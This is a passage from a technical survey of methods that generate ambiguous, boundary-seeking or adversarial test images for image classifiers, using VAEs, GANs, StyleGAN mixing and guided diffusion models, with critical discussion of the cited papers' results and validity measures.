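where p is the classifier's output for "5" on the image G(z). The first factor favours codes that the generator normally receives, and the second favours outputs near c. Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05. With c = 0.5, the second factor is 0.61 for an output of 0.55, 0.14 for 0.6 and only 0.0003 for 0.7. With ten classes, they use one such factor to bring two chosen classes close to a tie and another to keep both well ahead of the remaining eight.

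Few codes drawn at random would give p = 0.5, so Booth and colleagues search for them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The simplest version starts from one code and proposes a small random change. The chain always moves to the new code if its density is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. For example, if two codes are equally typical, the chain would have a 22% chance of accepting a step from an output of 0.55 to one of 0.6. After enough steps, the visited codes follow the desired distribution. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Booth and colleagues used a faster version that follows gradients through the classifier and the generator.

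The exponent in the second factor is the negative of the squared error in GASTeNv2's Gaussian loss. Here, however, σ does act as a tolerance, because a sampler also produces outputs near 0.5, in proportion to their density. If codes for all outputs near 0.5 were equally common, about 68% of the samples would fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

With a VAE as the generator, Booth and colleagues found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes. For images between 1 and 7, the classifier's average output was 0.49 for each class. They found none for 0 and 7, which look very different. Only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images had two outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, and these covered ten pairs. Fashion-MNIST had 162 such images, covering 12 pairs. Booth and colleagues note that people could readily classify some of the generated images.

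The sampler rarely found ambiguous images with a GAN, although the GAN's digits were much more realistic than the VAE's (FID 11.8 versus 72.3). Either the sampler could not move efficiently through the GAN's latent space, or the classifier almost never gave tied scores to sharp, realistic digits. To find out, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to split its output evenly between each digit and the next, so that every 0 scored 0.5 for "0" and 0.5 for "1". With the same GAN, the sampler then found images with tied scores for all ten pairs, and the researchers concluded that realistic digits rarely cause ties in an ordinary classifier.

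This test was much easier than the original problem because nearly every 0 from the GAN is a tie for the modified classifier, so the sampler did not have to find a rare region. An ordinary classifier gives most of the GAN's images an output close to 0 or 1, where the gradient towards 0.5 almost vanishes, so the sampler may have missed some ambiguous images. Still, the 12 cases among 10,000 test images confirm that such digits are scarce. GASTeN addresses this by changing the generator until it often produces them.

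### From ambiguous images to confident errors

Setting c to 1 instead of 0.5 makes Bayes-TrEx return images that the classifier confidently labels "5". Most of them would be proper 5s, so to find errors, Booth and colleagues also trained the GAN on a data set without the target class. If the GAN's training data contains no 5s, a generated image that the classifier confidently labels "5" should be a mistake.

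Average confidence in the wrong digit was between 0.95 and 0.99. The classifier read some thin 8s as 1s, and some styles of 6 and 9 as 4s, which people might also confuse. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier mistook chunky shoes for bags. The label problem is not entirely solved, because a GAN trained without 1s can still draw an 8 so thin that "1" is a reasonable answer.

The correct labels are certain in CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, because a list of objects defines each scene. The classifier labeled one scene without a sphere as containing exactly one, with 97.1% confidence. When Booth and colleagues removed a small red cylinder, that confidence fell to 0.1%. They also generated scenes without cylinders that the classifier confidently labeled as containing two, an error that did not occur in the 15,000 test images. Such scenes were hard to find,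 however, and the average confidence over all samples from this search was only 55%.

Classifiers also make confident errors on real test sets, but many of these come from wrong labels. Booth and colleagues checked the 84 MNIST test images that their classifier got wrong with at least 85% confidence, and found that 60 were mislabeled.

Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers. One had been adapted to handwriting with unlabelled MNIST digits, which raised its accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%. The adapted classifier was right on 72% of the images it labelled with high confidence, and the other was right on 80% of its own. They take this as a sign that the adapted classifier is overconfident. But they labelled only ten images per digit for each classifier, and a gap of eight points between two samples of 100 could easily be chance.

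### Mixing the styles of two classes

Search-based testing tools usually need only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches the latent space of a VAE by changing one coordinate of the code at a time and keeping each change that brings the image closer to a chosen goal. In one demonstration, the same search on raw pixels reached the goal equally well but produced noise instead of a digit. Kang et al. also used SINVAD to look for images near the decision boundary, and judged the images it found to be visually in between two digits.

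Changing one coordinate of an ordinary latent code can affect shape, texture and colour together. For finer control, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built their tool, Mimicry, on StyleGAN, which first converts the random code into a second code w with a separate part for each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three parts mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control textures and smaller structures, and the last ones control colour.

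Mimicry generates an image of a chosen class, say a 5, and draws again if the classifier does not label it "5". It then looks up the classifier's second most likely class. If that is "6", Mimicry generates a 6 and mixes the two codes layer by layer:

$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w^{5}_l + (1-\kappa_l)\, w^{6}_l$$

A weight κ of 0.3 in the early layers and 1 in the late ones would give an image shaped mostly like the 6 in the colours of the 5. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of such weight vectors, combines and varies the better ones, and tries to minimise

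$$\frac{|p_5 - p_6|}{p_5 + p_6}$$

Outputs of 0.6 and 0.3 score 0.33, and a tie scores zero. Weißl and colleagues describe the measure as higher for more balanced outputs, but the printed formula gives those outputs lower scores. They also intend it to reward images for which the two classes hold most of the probability. It does this only when the two outputs differ, since a tie at 0.05 scores zero even if a third class has the remaining 0.9. Mimicry can switch to a different second class during the search, which should make such ties less common.

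A second objective rewards weight vectors that differ from earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, it pushed many weights towards 0 or 1, so Mimicry took most layers almost entirely from one parent image. Without this objective, the weights were more evenly spread.

### How Mimicry compares with earlier tools

Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. All the classifiers used the same wide ResNet architecture. They compared Mimicry with a 2024 version of SINVAD and, on the three simpler data sets, with DeepJanus. DeepJanus converts an image into a line drawing and shifts its control points to find pairs of similar drawings that the classifier labels differently. Each tool could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per image and had to produce ten images per class.

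Mimicry's images were generally closest to a tie. Weißl and colleagues' tests only partly support their claim that it significantly outperforms SINVAD and DeepJanus in closeness to the boundary and in the range of classes reached. On MNIST, its images were not significantly closer to the boundary than SINVAD's (p = 0.28). It reached a significantly wider range of classes than SINVAD only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and than DeepJanus only on SVHN.

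The tools differed most clearly in how often the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two after the search. This happened in at most 1% of Mimicry's images on the first four data sets and in 7% on ImageNet. For SINVAD, the share rose from 1% on MNIST to 30% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. This comparison favors Mimicry because its objective always includes the original class, while the other two tools do not target a particular pair of classes.

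For each data set, about 20 crowd workers then judged ten images per tool, selecting every class they recognised or "not applicable". The table gives the results as percentages. "Target" is the other class at the boundary, and "any class" is the study's measure of validity.

| Data set | Tool | Saw original class | Saw target class | Saw any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46.0 | 42.2 | 96.5 |
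| MNIST | SINVAD | 36.0 | 26.8 | 79.0 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69.0 | 9.0 | 83.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 41.7 | 28.0 | 94.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SINVAD | 27.2 | 21.0 | 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepJanus | 26.6 | 20.7 | 81.6 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24.0 | 32.5 | 86.5 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 13.4 | 23.3 | 67.3 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 32.8 | 7.8 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47.0 | 8.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 25.5 | 12.0 | 58.9 |
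| ImageNet | Mimicry | 18.8 | 6.4 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24.3 | 6.4 | 70.7 |

On MNIST, people saw the original and target digits in Mimicry's images almost equally often. Truly ambiguous digits would produce this result, but so would a set of half clear 5s and half clear 6s. Distinguishing the two cases requires the answers for each image, and the paper reports only averages. On CIFAR-10, people saw the original class five times as often as the target, although the classifier was close to undecided, so most of those images were probably not ambiguous to people. With only ten images per tool, a single odd image can shift a percentage by up to ten points.

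### When is a generated test valid?

A test image is valid if it belongs to the kind of input the classifier is meant to handle. A wrong or undecided answer on an invalid image reveals little about how the classifier will behave in use. Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella examined this problem in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), and Weißl and colleagues take their measure of validity from that study.

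The measure is lenient because an image passes if a person recognises any class in it. On ImageNet, people recognised some class in 71.1% of the judgements of Mimicry's images, but the original and target classes together account for only 25.2%. A picture meant to lie between a hen and an ostrich would count as valid if people saw a stingray, so a valid image may still have the wrong label.

Human checks are slow, so testers would like to automate them. A common approach is to train a VAE on real images, pass each test image through it, and reject the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. This should catch static, broken strokes and other patterns unlike anything in the training data. Kang and colleagues found a similar signal in the classifier's internal activations. In the examples they plotted, images from the latent search produced activations close to those for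 real digits, while the activations for images from the pixel search were farther away.

This kind of check cannot detect whether a valid image has kept its label. If a search turns a 5 into a well-drawn 3, the VAE will reconstruct the 3 accurately and the image will pass. The check can also accept blurred hybrids, which VAEs tend to produce themselves, and it may reject unusual handwriting that people read easily. Rejecting unusual images is a particular problem for boundary testing, because ambiguous digits are rare in the training data and a strict threshold would remove many of them.

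An image can resemble both classes without being valid. Booth and colleagues sampled Fashion-MNIST images between T-shirts and trousers, and most had short sleeves at the top and two legs at the bottom. The classifier gave both classes a substantial score, but few people would call these images either T-shirts or trousers.

Simpler image statistics can also mislead. To detect images that a tool had only blurred, Weißl and colleagues measured how much sharp detail the tool had added or removed. DeepJanus scored best, but largely because it draws in pure black and white, which creates hard edges. Weißl and colleagues suggest that large language models might help judge images in future, since even people struggled with the ImageNet hybrids.

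### Search or a trained generator?

Mimicry took about 79 seconds per MNIST image and 413 seconds per ImageNet image. SINVAD took 3 to 8 seconds, partly because it often stopped early. Bayes-TrEx took 1.18 seconds per step on MNIST, or about 39 minutes for a full run of 2,000 steps. Consecutive samples in a run tend to be similar. Once its autoencoders are trained, DeepDIG needs little computation per image, only two passes through the autoencoders and a short series of classifications.

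A trained GASTeN generator takes almost no time to produce images. One GASTeN version produced 4,777 images near the boundary in a batch of 10,000. Mimicry would take about 105 hours to produce as many, though its images are usually closer to a tie between classes. If we assume for illustration that training a GASTeN generator and trying out settings takes three hours, Mimicry would be faster for up to about 137 images. Mimicry also needs a StyleGAN, but the same one works for every classifier trained on the same kind of data.

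Both approaches should be compared with a simpler baseline, which draws images from an unmodified generator and keeps those near the boundary. At the rate Booth and colleagues found in the MNIST test set, 15,000 random digits would include about 18 with two outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Mimicry may use 15,000 classifier queries to make one image. The rate depends on the classifier, and most of the 18 would come from pairs of digits that are easily confused, so the baseline would be of little use for pairs that are rarely confused. Weißl and colleagues do not include this baseline in their comparison.

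Search offers more control over the target. In Bayes-TrEx, a user can change the target confidence without retraining anything, whereas GASTeNv2 requires training the generator again. When Booth and colleagues asked Bayes-TrEx for confidences of 0.6 for "8" and 0.4 for "9", the samples averaged 0.58 and 0.37. Mimicry lets the user choose the original class, but the other is whichever class the classifier ranks second. DeepDIG works for any pair of classes but only searches for samples that the classifier scores equally for both.

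Diversity is harder to compare because the papers measure it differently or not at all. A trained generator can suffer mode collapse. A Markov chain can stay in one region of latent space for a whole run. Booth and colleagues restrict their method to low-dimensional latent spaces because sampling in larger ones is still an open problem. DeepDIG makes at most one boundary image per source image and direction, so its variety comes from the training set. Mimicry's novelty objective compares mixing weights instead of finished images, and different weights can produce nearly the same image.

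## Steering diffusion models towards the boundary or across it

Since about 2023, researchers have also used diffusion models to make both adversarial and boundary-seeking images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. To train one, researchers mix each real image x₀ with noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As t rises, ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the last mixture is practically pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from the mixture, and rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

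$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This estimate is blurred when there is a lot of noise, so the sampler mixes it with slightly less noise than before, runs the network again, and repeats until no noise is left. Stable Diffusion works on the latent codes of its VAE instead of pixels and takes a text prompt as an extra input at every step.

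A classifier can influence each of these steps. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) derives the method from Bayes' theorem:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t|y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y|x_t)$$

The denoising network supplies the first term on the right, which pulls towards realistic images. The classifier supplies the second, which pulls towards class y. More generally, one can choose any loss L on the classifier's output and change the predicted noise to

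$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} L$$

where s is the guidance strength. A loss that is lowest when the classifier chooses a wrong class makes this an attack, and a loss that is lowest at a tie makes boundary-seeking samples.

Unlike GASTeN, this method needs no new training for each classifier, because the diffusion model stays frozen too. The same Stable Diffusion model can make large, detailed photographs of most everyday objects. However, each image takes much more computation. A GAN's generator needs one pass per image, while a guided diffusion model needs dozens or hundreds of steps, many of which also backpropagate through the classifier, the VAE's decoder and the denoising network.

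The classifier under test has usually been trained only on clean images, so most methods give it the estimate x̂₀ instead of the noisy mixture. Its gradient can still be misleading because, as in pixel attacks, the quickest way to change the output is often a faint pattern that people cannot see. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that guidance from an ordinary classifier failed on pictures of faces and sports balls unless the researchers stabilised it, for example with a moving average. A hidden pattern may not matter to an attacker, but it is a problem for someone looking for ambiguous images, because it can produce a tie between classes on a picture of an obvious Labrador.

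### NatADiff

Ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain something typical of the wrong class. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, show examples that ResNet-50 misclassified. It labelled a scene with a school bus beside snowbanks "snowplow", and a snail with a dark shadow "cockroach". Different classifiers tend to learn the same shortcuts, so these errors often transfer between them. NatADiff tries to produce such errors by steering the image towards a mixture of the true class y and the adversarial class ỹ:

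$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\rho\, v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g$$

Here v_y is the change in the predicted noise when the prompt names the true class, for example "burger", and v_{y∩ỹ} is the change when the prompt names both classes, as in "banana and burger". The setting μ divides the guidance between the two prompts. Collins and colleagues used μ = 0.2 and ω = ρ = 7.5, which gives the burger prompt a weight of 6 and the combined prompt 1.5.

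The last term, g, is the classifier's gradient towards "banana", scaled to length 1. To compute it, NatADiff averages the classifier's logits over several transformed copies of the estimated clean image. Transformations such as rotation and cropping disrupt faint adversarial patterns but leave a visible banana shape intact, so the gradient favours visible features. During part of the sampling, NatADiff also repeatedly adds noise back and removes it again, so that the diffusion model can repair damage from the guidance. If the finished image does not fool the classifier, NatADiff tries again with stronger guidance, up to five attempts in total.

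Collins and colleagues either chose the adversarial class at random or picked the class with the most similar name. They measured similarity with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable vectors. The table gives some of their ImageNet results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates are percentages, and the second column averages the published rates for the eight other classifiers. ACA is a diffusion attack that alters an existing photograph. "Classifier guidance" is AdvDiff, an earlier method that uses only the true-class prompt and the classifier's gradient. The last two columns give the FID to ordinary ImageNet validation images and to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong.

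| Attack | ResNet-50 | Eight others | Inception Score | FID, validation | FID, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | – | – | – |
| ACA | 78.8 | 49.6 | 23.9 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Classifier guidance, random class | 99.6 | 31.4 | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Classifier guidance, similar class | 99.9 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
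| NatADiff, random class | 96.9 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3 | 64.3 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

When the target was a similar class, NatADiff transferred best to all eight classifiers. With a random target class, it did slightly worse than ACA on three of the four transformers. PGD is a weak baseline here because it isn't designed to transfer, and the comparison includes no attack like OPS, which is designed to.

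The two versions of NatADiff have different strengths. Collins and colleagues say that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than those from classifier guidance alone, but this holds only for random classes (77.3 against 92.4). The version that transfers best is slightly further from natural errors than classifier guidance is. It has the better Inception Score, but Collins and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can be minor, such as confusing two similar dog breeds. Small differences in FID mean little in this table, since real photographs have a worse FID to the validation images than several sets of generated images do.

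The combined prompt also accounts for less of the improvement than the method's description suggests. Averaged over all nine classifiers, the success rate with random classes was 39.0% for classifier guidance and 56.8% for NatADiff. With μ = 0, which removes only the combined prompt, it was 52.1%. So about 13 of the 18 percentage points came from the other changes, such as the transformed copies, the repeated denoising and the earlier start to the classifier's guidance.

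The baseline is also a problem. An image counts as a success if the classifier's answer differs from the class in the prompt, but the table's "no attack" row uses real photographs, not unguided Stable Diffusion images. With the large transformer ViT-H as the surrogate and random classes, classifier guidance fooled each of the eight other classifiers between 31.9% and 36.0% of the time. Attacks that barely change the image don't usually have such similar success rates across very different networks. More likely, roughly 30% of the Stable Diffusion images don't match their ImageNet class well enough for any classifier to recognize it, for example because the class name has a second meaning. If so, the right comparison for NatADiff's 64.3% is about 30%, not 5.7%.

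The label problem is clearest when μ increases. Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 increased average success from 52.1% to 69.5% and also improved the Inception Score. But some of the images showed both objects, and in others the adversarial class had completely replaced the true one. An attack that turns a burger into a banana in this way still counts as a success. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 partly because they saw no such images when they inspected samples at that setting by hand.

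### RiskyDiff

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, try to prevent this drift during sampling. They want images that a classifier gets wrong but people would still assign to the intended class, so that developers can add them to the training data with the correct label. Their method, RiskyDiff, uses a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a CLIP image vector as well as a text prompt.

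To make a cat, RiskyDiff first computes the mean and variance of the CLIP vectors of real cat photographs and draws new vectors from a Gaussian distribution with those values. A small network, trained on the classifier's past mistakes, then selects vectors that are likely to lead to an error. During sampling, the guidance raises the score

$$S = \ell\big(f(\hat{x}),\,y\big) + \lambda\; h(\hat{x})\cdot e_y$$

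where x̂ is the current estimate of the clean image. The first term is the classifier's loss for the correct class, which rises as the classifier gets the image wrong. The second is the similarity between the image's CLIP vector h(x̂) and the vector e_y of the class name, and λ sets its weight.

The two terms work against each other. On NICO++, a data set of objects in different surroundings, ResNet-50 misclassified 41.3% of the images with λ = 0, 40.2% with the chosen value of 0.0001, and 15.9% with λ = 0.1. Strengthening the guidance by raising s from 10 to 50 increased the error rate from 40.2% to 73.8%, but Yu and colleagues found many more images that no longer showed the intended class when s was above 20.

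On ImageNet, RiskyDiff's images fooled the four target classifiers 68% to 72% of the time. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled the other three about 40% of the time. On NICO++, the transfer rate was only 6% to 13%. RiskyDiff took about nine seconds per image, while NatADiff took about 103 seconds on a newer graphics card.

Yu and colleagues also tested AdvDiff, the classifier-guidance method in the NatADiff table. In their experiments, it fooled ResNet-50 12.5% of the time on ImageNet, while Collins and colleagues reported more than 99%. The two groups used different diffusion models and settings, and Collins and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per image. Comparisons between these methods therefore depend heavily on how each group sets up its competitors' methods.

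Yu and colleagues checked whether the images kept their class by looking at examples and by retraining classifiers with the images added, since wrong labels should make a classifier worse. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding RiskyDiff's images raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.7%, while adding AdvDiff's left it unchanged. Adding unsteered images from the same diffusion model raised it to 79.4%. On NICO++, ResNet-50's accuracy on familiar surroundings was 82.9% without added images, 80.1% with AdvDiff's and 85.1% with RiskyDiff's.

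These results suggest that RiskyDiff's images have fewer wrong labels than AdvDiff's, but they don't show what share of the labels is correct. Some wrong labels are acceptable in a training set if the other images are useful. Asking people to label a few hundred images would directly measure the share of correct labels.

### Stress test guidance

A group at the universities of Porto and Leiden, including researchers who worked on GASTeN, has moved from GANs to diffusion models to generate samples near the decision boundary. *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, an undated poster by Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, presents a method called stress test guidance, which they mark as submitted and under review. The method steers Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the gradient of the classifier under test. The user specifies the desired classifier outputs, for example 0.5 for "golden retriever", 0.5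 for "labrador retriever" and 0 for three other breeds.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's outputs F(x) are from the desired outputs B:

$$\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,F(x)) = \sum_i B_i \log\frac{B_i}{F(x)_i}$$

Classes with a desired output of 0 drop out of the sum, and the divergence is zero only when the outputs for the two retrievers are both 0.5. In the poster's examples, outputs of 0.48 and 0.42 give a divergence of 0.11, and outputs of 0.10 and 0.88 give 0.52.

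Unlike Mimicry's measure, this score penalises a tie between two low outputs. If both are 0.05, the divergence is 2.3. But the score also penalises unequal outputs, and it doesn't show which of the two faults an image has. A tie at 0.3 each, with the remaining 0.4 on other breeds, has a divergence of 0.51, almost the same as the poster's lopsided split of 0.10 and 0.88. The first image is on the boundary between the two retrievers, as long as no other breed scores higher, while the second is an almost certain Labrador. Anyone using the score to select images should therefore also look at the outputs.

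Using the divergence as a guidance loss would also avoid the weak gradients of the GASTeN losses. With two classes, its slope with respect to the logit lead is p − 0.5. For an image of a plain golden retriever with a classifier output of 0.98, the slope is 0.48, compared with 0.02 for GASTeN's confusion distance with a weight of 1. The guidance towards the boundary is therefore strongest for images furthest from it and weakens smoothly as they approach.

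The poster gives these example scores but no success rate, image-quality measure or human labels, so it's too early to say whether stress test guidance eases the conflict between realism and closeness to the boundary that limited GASTeN. Dog breeds may be an easier case than digits, because crosses between golden retrievers and Labradors exist and look like ordinary dogs. The classifier is a ViT-B/16 with 98% accuracy, and the loss doesn't rule out a clear Labrador with a faint adversarial pattern. Gomes and colleagues list it as an open question whether a boundary region reflects ambiguity, noise, difficult images or images unlike the training data.

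*GUIDE* (2024) steers a diffusion model towards the boundary to make practice images for a classifier that is learning new classes. To test how close these images were to the boundary, the researchers applied a small FGSM-type change of fixed size to each one and counted how often the label changed. It changed much more often for the steered images than for ordinary generated ones. This test measures distance in pixels, while the KL divergence measures how balanced the outputs are, so an image can be close to the boundary by one measure but not by the other. For example, an undefended classifier may give an image an output of 0.98 even though a tiny change would push it across the boundary.

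### Images on which two classifiers disagree

A second classifier can take the place of a target output. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) searches for images to which one classifier, f, gives a high output for class y while another, g, gives a low one:

$$\max\; p_f(y\,|\,x) - p_g(y\,|\,x)$$

DiG-IN optimises the starting noise and the text inputs instead of adjusting the noise prediction at each step. Its sampler has no random steps, so these inputs determine the final image. The method generates an image from a prompt such as "a photograph of a koala", computes the gradient of the objective back through the whole denoising chain, adjusts the inputs, and generates the image again. This optimises the finished image instead of a blurred estimate, but every adjustment requires a full pass through the chain in both directions.

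Augustin and colleagues compared three pairs of ImageNet classifiers. In the first pair, f was a transformer trained to resist adversarial perturbations and g was a similar network with ordinary training. The search turned photographs into smooth, cartoon-like pictures with the same shapes. For one photograph of a cabbage, the robust network's output for the cabbage class rose from 0.57 to 0.82, while the ordinary network's fell from 0.95 to 0.00. People would still see a cabbage, so the ordinary network was wrong, apparently because it relied on texture.

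In the second pair, f was a CLIP classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose name has the text vector most similar to the image's, and g was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The search found errors by CLIP, which labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". In the third pair, ConvNeXt-B labelled empty wine glasses "goblet" and a transformer labelled them "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both answers as wrong, because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass.

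The search can therefore find a disagreement without a correct label, but a person still has to decide which classifier is wrong, or whether both are. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* combines a similar objective with one that targets images a single model is uncertain about, to produce images that different people may perceive differently.

Augustin and colleagues also searched a large image collection for real photographs of waffles, arch bridges and spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. For one photograph of a waffle, CLIP's output for "waffle iron" was 1.00, compared with 0.18 for ConvNeXt-B. Real photographs are better evidence of a fault than generated images alone, because they can't contain a hidden pattern from the optimisation.

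The waffle error also matters for RiskyDiff, which relies on CLIP to keep an image in its class. If its version of CLIP makes the same mistake, a picture of a waffle would score well as a "waffle iron". An ImageNet classifier that correctly rejected that label would then appear to be wrong.

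## How ambiguous samples and adversarial examples differ and overlap

Most attacks and boundary-seeking methods minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L(x') = R(x') + \lambda\,O(F(x'))$$

The term R is low when a sample x′ looks real or stays close to an existing image. The term O is low when the classifier's output F(x′) is the one the researcher wants, and λ sets the weight of O.

| Method | What R measures | Outputs with the lowest O |
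|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | distance from the original image | the wrong class ties or leads |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 5 | distance from the original image | the wrong class leads by at least 5 logit points |
| AdvGAN | discriminator's verdict, excess length of the perturbation | the wrong class ties or leads |
| GASTeN | discriminator's verdict | exactly 0.5 |
| Bayes-TrEx | how typical the latent code is | any value the user chooses |

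The output term in an attack's loss stops changing once the wrong class leads by enough, so a confident error gets no higher loss than a narrow one. A boundary-seeking term increases as the output moves away from its target in either direction. The two kinds of loss can still produce the same image if the attack has a margin of zero and R penalises every change.

### A linear example

Take a linear classifier of 5s and 3s with 784 weights, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Its score is the lead of "5" over "3". A plain 5 has a score of 4, which gives an output of 0.982. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by δ and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by δ, so that all 784 changes push the score down:

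$$\text{score} = 4 - 784 \times 0.1 \times \delta = 4 - 78.4\,\delta$$

At δ = 0.051, the score is 0 and the output is 0.5. At twice that change, 0.102, the score is −4 and the output is 0.018, so the classifier assigns "3" the same probability it originally assigned "5".

A change of 0.051 is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels, a faint speckle over a digit that anyone would still read as a 5. Random speckle of the same strength would look similar to a person but would typically shift the score by only 0.14, because most of the 784 contributions would cancel, leaving the output near 0.98. These figures are computed without limits on pixel values. Most pixels in an MNIST image are already black and cannot get darker, so a real attack would have to change the pixels that can still move by roughly twice as much.

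DeepFool looks for the nearest point on the boundary. For the largest change to any single pixel, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a step that becomes, with two classes and a linear score f,

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Here it changes each pixel by 4/78.4, which is the same 0.051. The Euclidean version gives the same image because all the weights have the same size, and the length of the change is 1.43. DeepFool then enlarges the change by 2%, which moves the output from 0.5 to 0.48.

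Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 0 ends at the same place. A change of length d in the best direction lowers the score to 4 − 2.8d, so the attack minimises

$$d^2 + c\,\max(4 - 2.8d,\; 0)$$

With c = 0.5, the minimum is at d = 0.7, where the output is still 0.88 and the attack fails. As c grows, the minimum moves towards the boundary at d = 1.43 and reaches it when c = 1.02. It stays there for any larger c because the penalty is flat beyond the boundary. With κ = 4 and a large enough c, the minimum would be at d = 2.86, where the output is 0.018.

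Now replace the penalty with GASTeN's confusion distance and a weight of 20:

$$d^2 + 20\,|p - 0.5|$$

The minimum is again at d = 1.43. The attack and the boundary-seeking loss produce the same picture, a plain 5 with faint speckle and an output of 0.5. The sample is low-confidence but not truly ambiguous. GASTeN itself has no term for the distance to an original image, so its generator can draw a hybrid of the two digits instead, but its loss doesn't require it to.

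### Four cases

Whether the classifier is unsure and whether people are unsure are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | People are sure | People are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier is sure** | a plain 5 with an output of 0.98, or the same 5 after a strong attack, with an output of 0.02 | an 8 so thin that it could be a 1, which the classifier labels "1" with 97% confidence |
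| **Classifier is unsure** | the speckled 5 with an output of 0.5 | a shape between an 8 and a 3, with nearly equal scores for both |

The classifier's output shows which row an image belongs to, but only people can decide on the column.

Images on which only the classifier is unsure seem to be more common than ambiguous ones, even in ordinary test data. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) took the 300 MNIST test images for which a classifier's output had the highest entropy, meaning that it was spread most evenly over the classes. They inspected these images by eye and found 18 that might be ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not recognisable as digits, and others were clear digits that the classifier was unsure about.

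"People are unsure" can mean that everyone hesitates over an image, or that half confidently see a 5 and the other half a 3. It can also mean that people see no digit at all, in which case the image is invalid rather than ambiguous.

### A definition of true ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues define true ambiguity without reference to any classifier. Let P(c | x) be the probability that input x belongs to class c in the real distribution of labels. The input is truly ambiguous if and only if

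$$P(c\,|\,x) > 0 \quad \text{for more than one class } c$$

They stress that the inputs on a classifier's decision boundary differ from the truly ambiguous ones, since an input on the boundary may clearly belong to one class or to none. In simple tasks that people know perfectly, such as reading digits, they count an input as truly ambiguous if people are unsure of its class.

Read literally, the definition is so broad that it includes a digit with a 99.9% chance of being a 5 and a 0.1% chance of being a 3. The definition also relies on a distribution that nobody can observe directly. Applying it therefore requires a threshold and a way to estimate the probabilities. AmbiGuess, the generator Weiss and colleagues built, provides both.

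### How AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images

AmbiGuess trains an autoencoder on only two classes at a time, such as 0s and 7s. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, a line from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the region of the 4s, where the decoder would produce a 4.

The training also includes a discriminator that takes latent codes, instead of images, as input. It learns to distinguish the codes that the encoder assigns to real images from random draws around a centre chosen for each class, for example (−3, 0) for 0s and (3, 0) for 7s. The encoder learns to make its codes indistinguishable from these draws, so the two classes form separate clusters. With a standard deviation of 1, the point (0, 0) is three standard deviations from both centres, and very few real images have codes near it. Weiss and colleagues expect the decoder to produce a mixture of the two digits from codes in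 this region.

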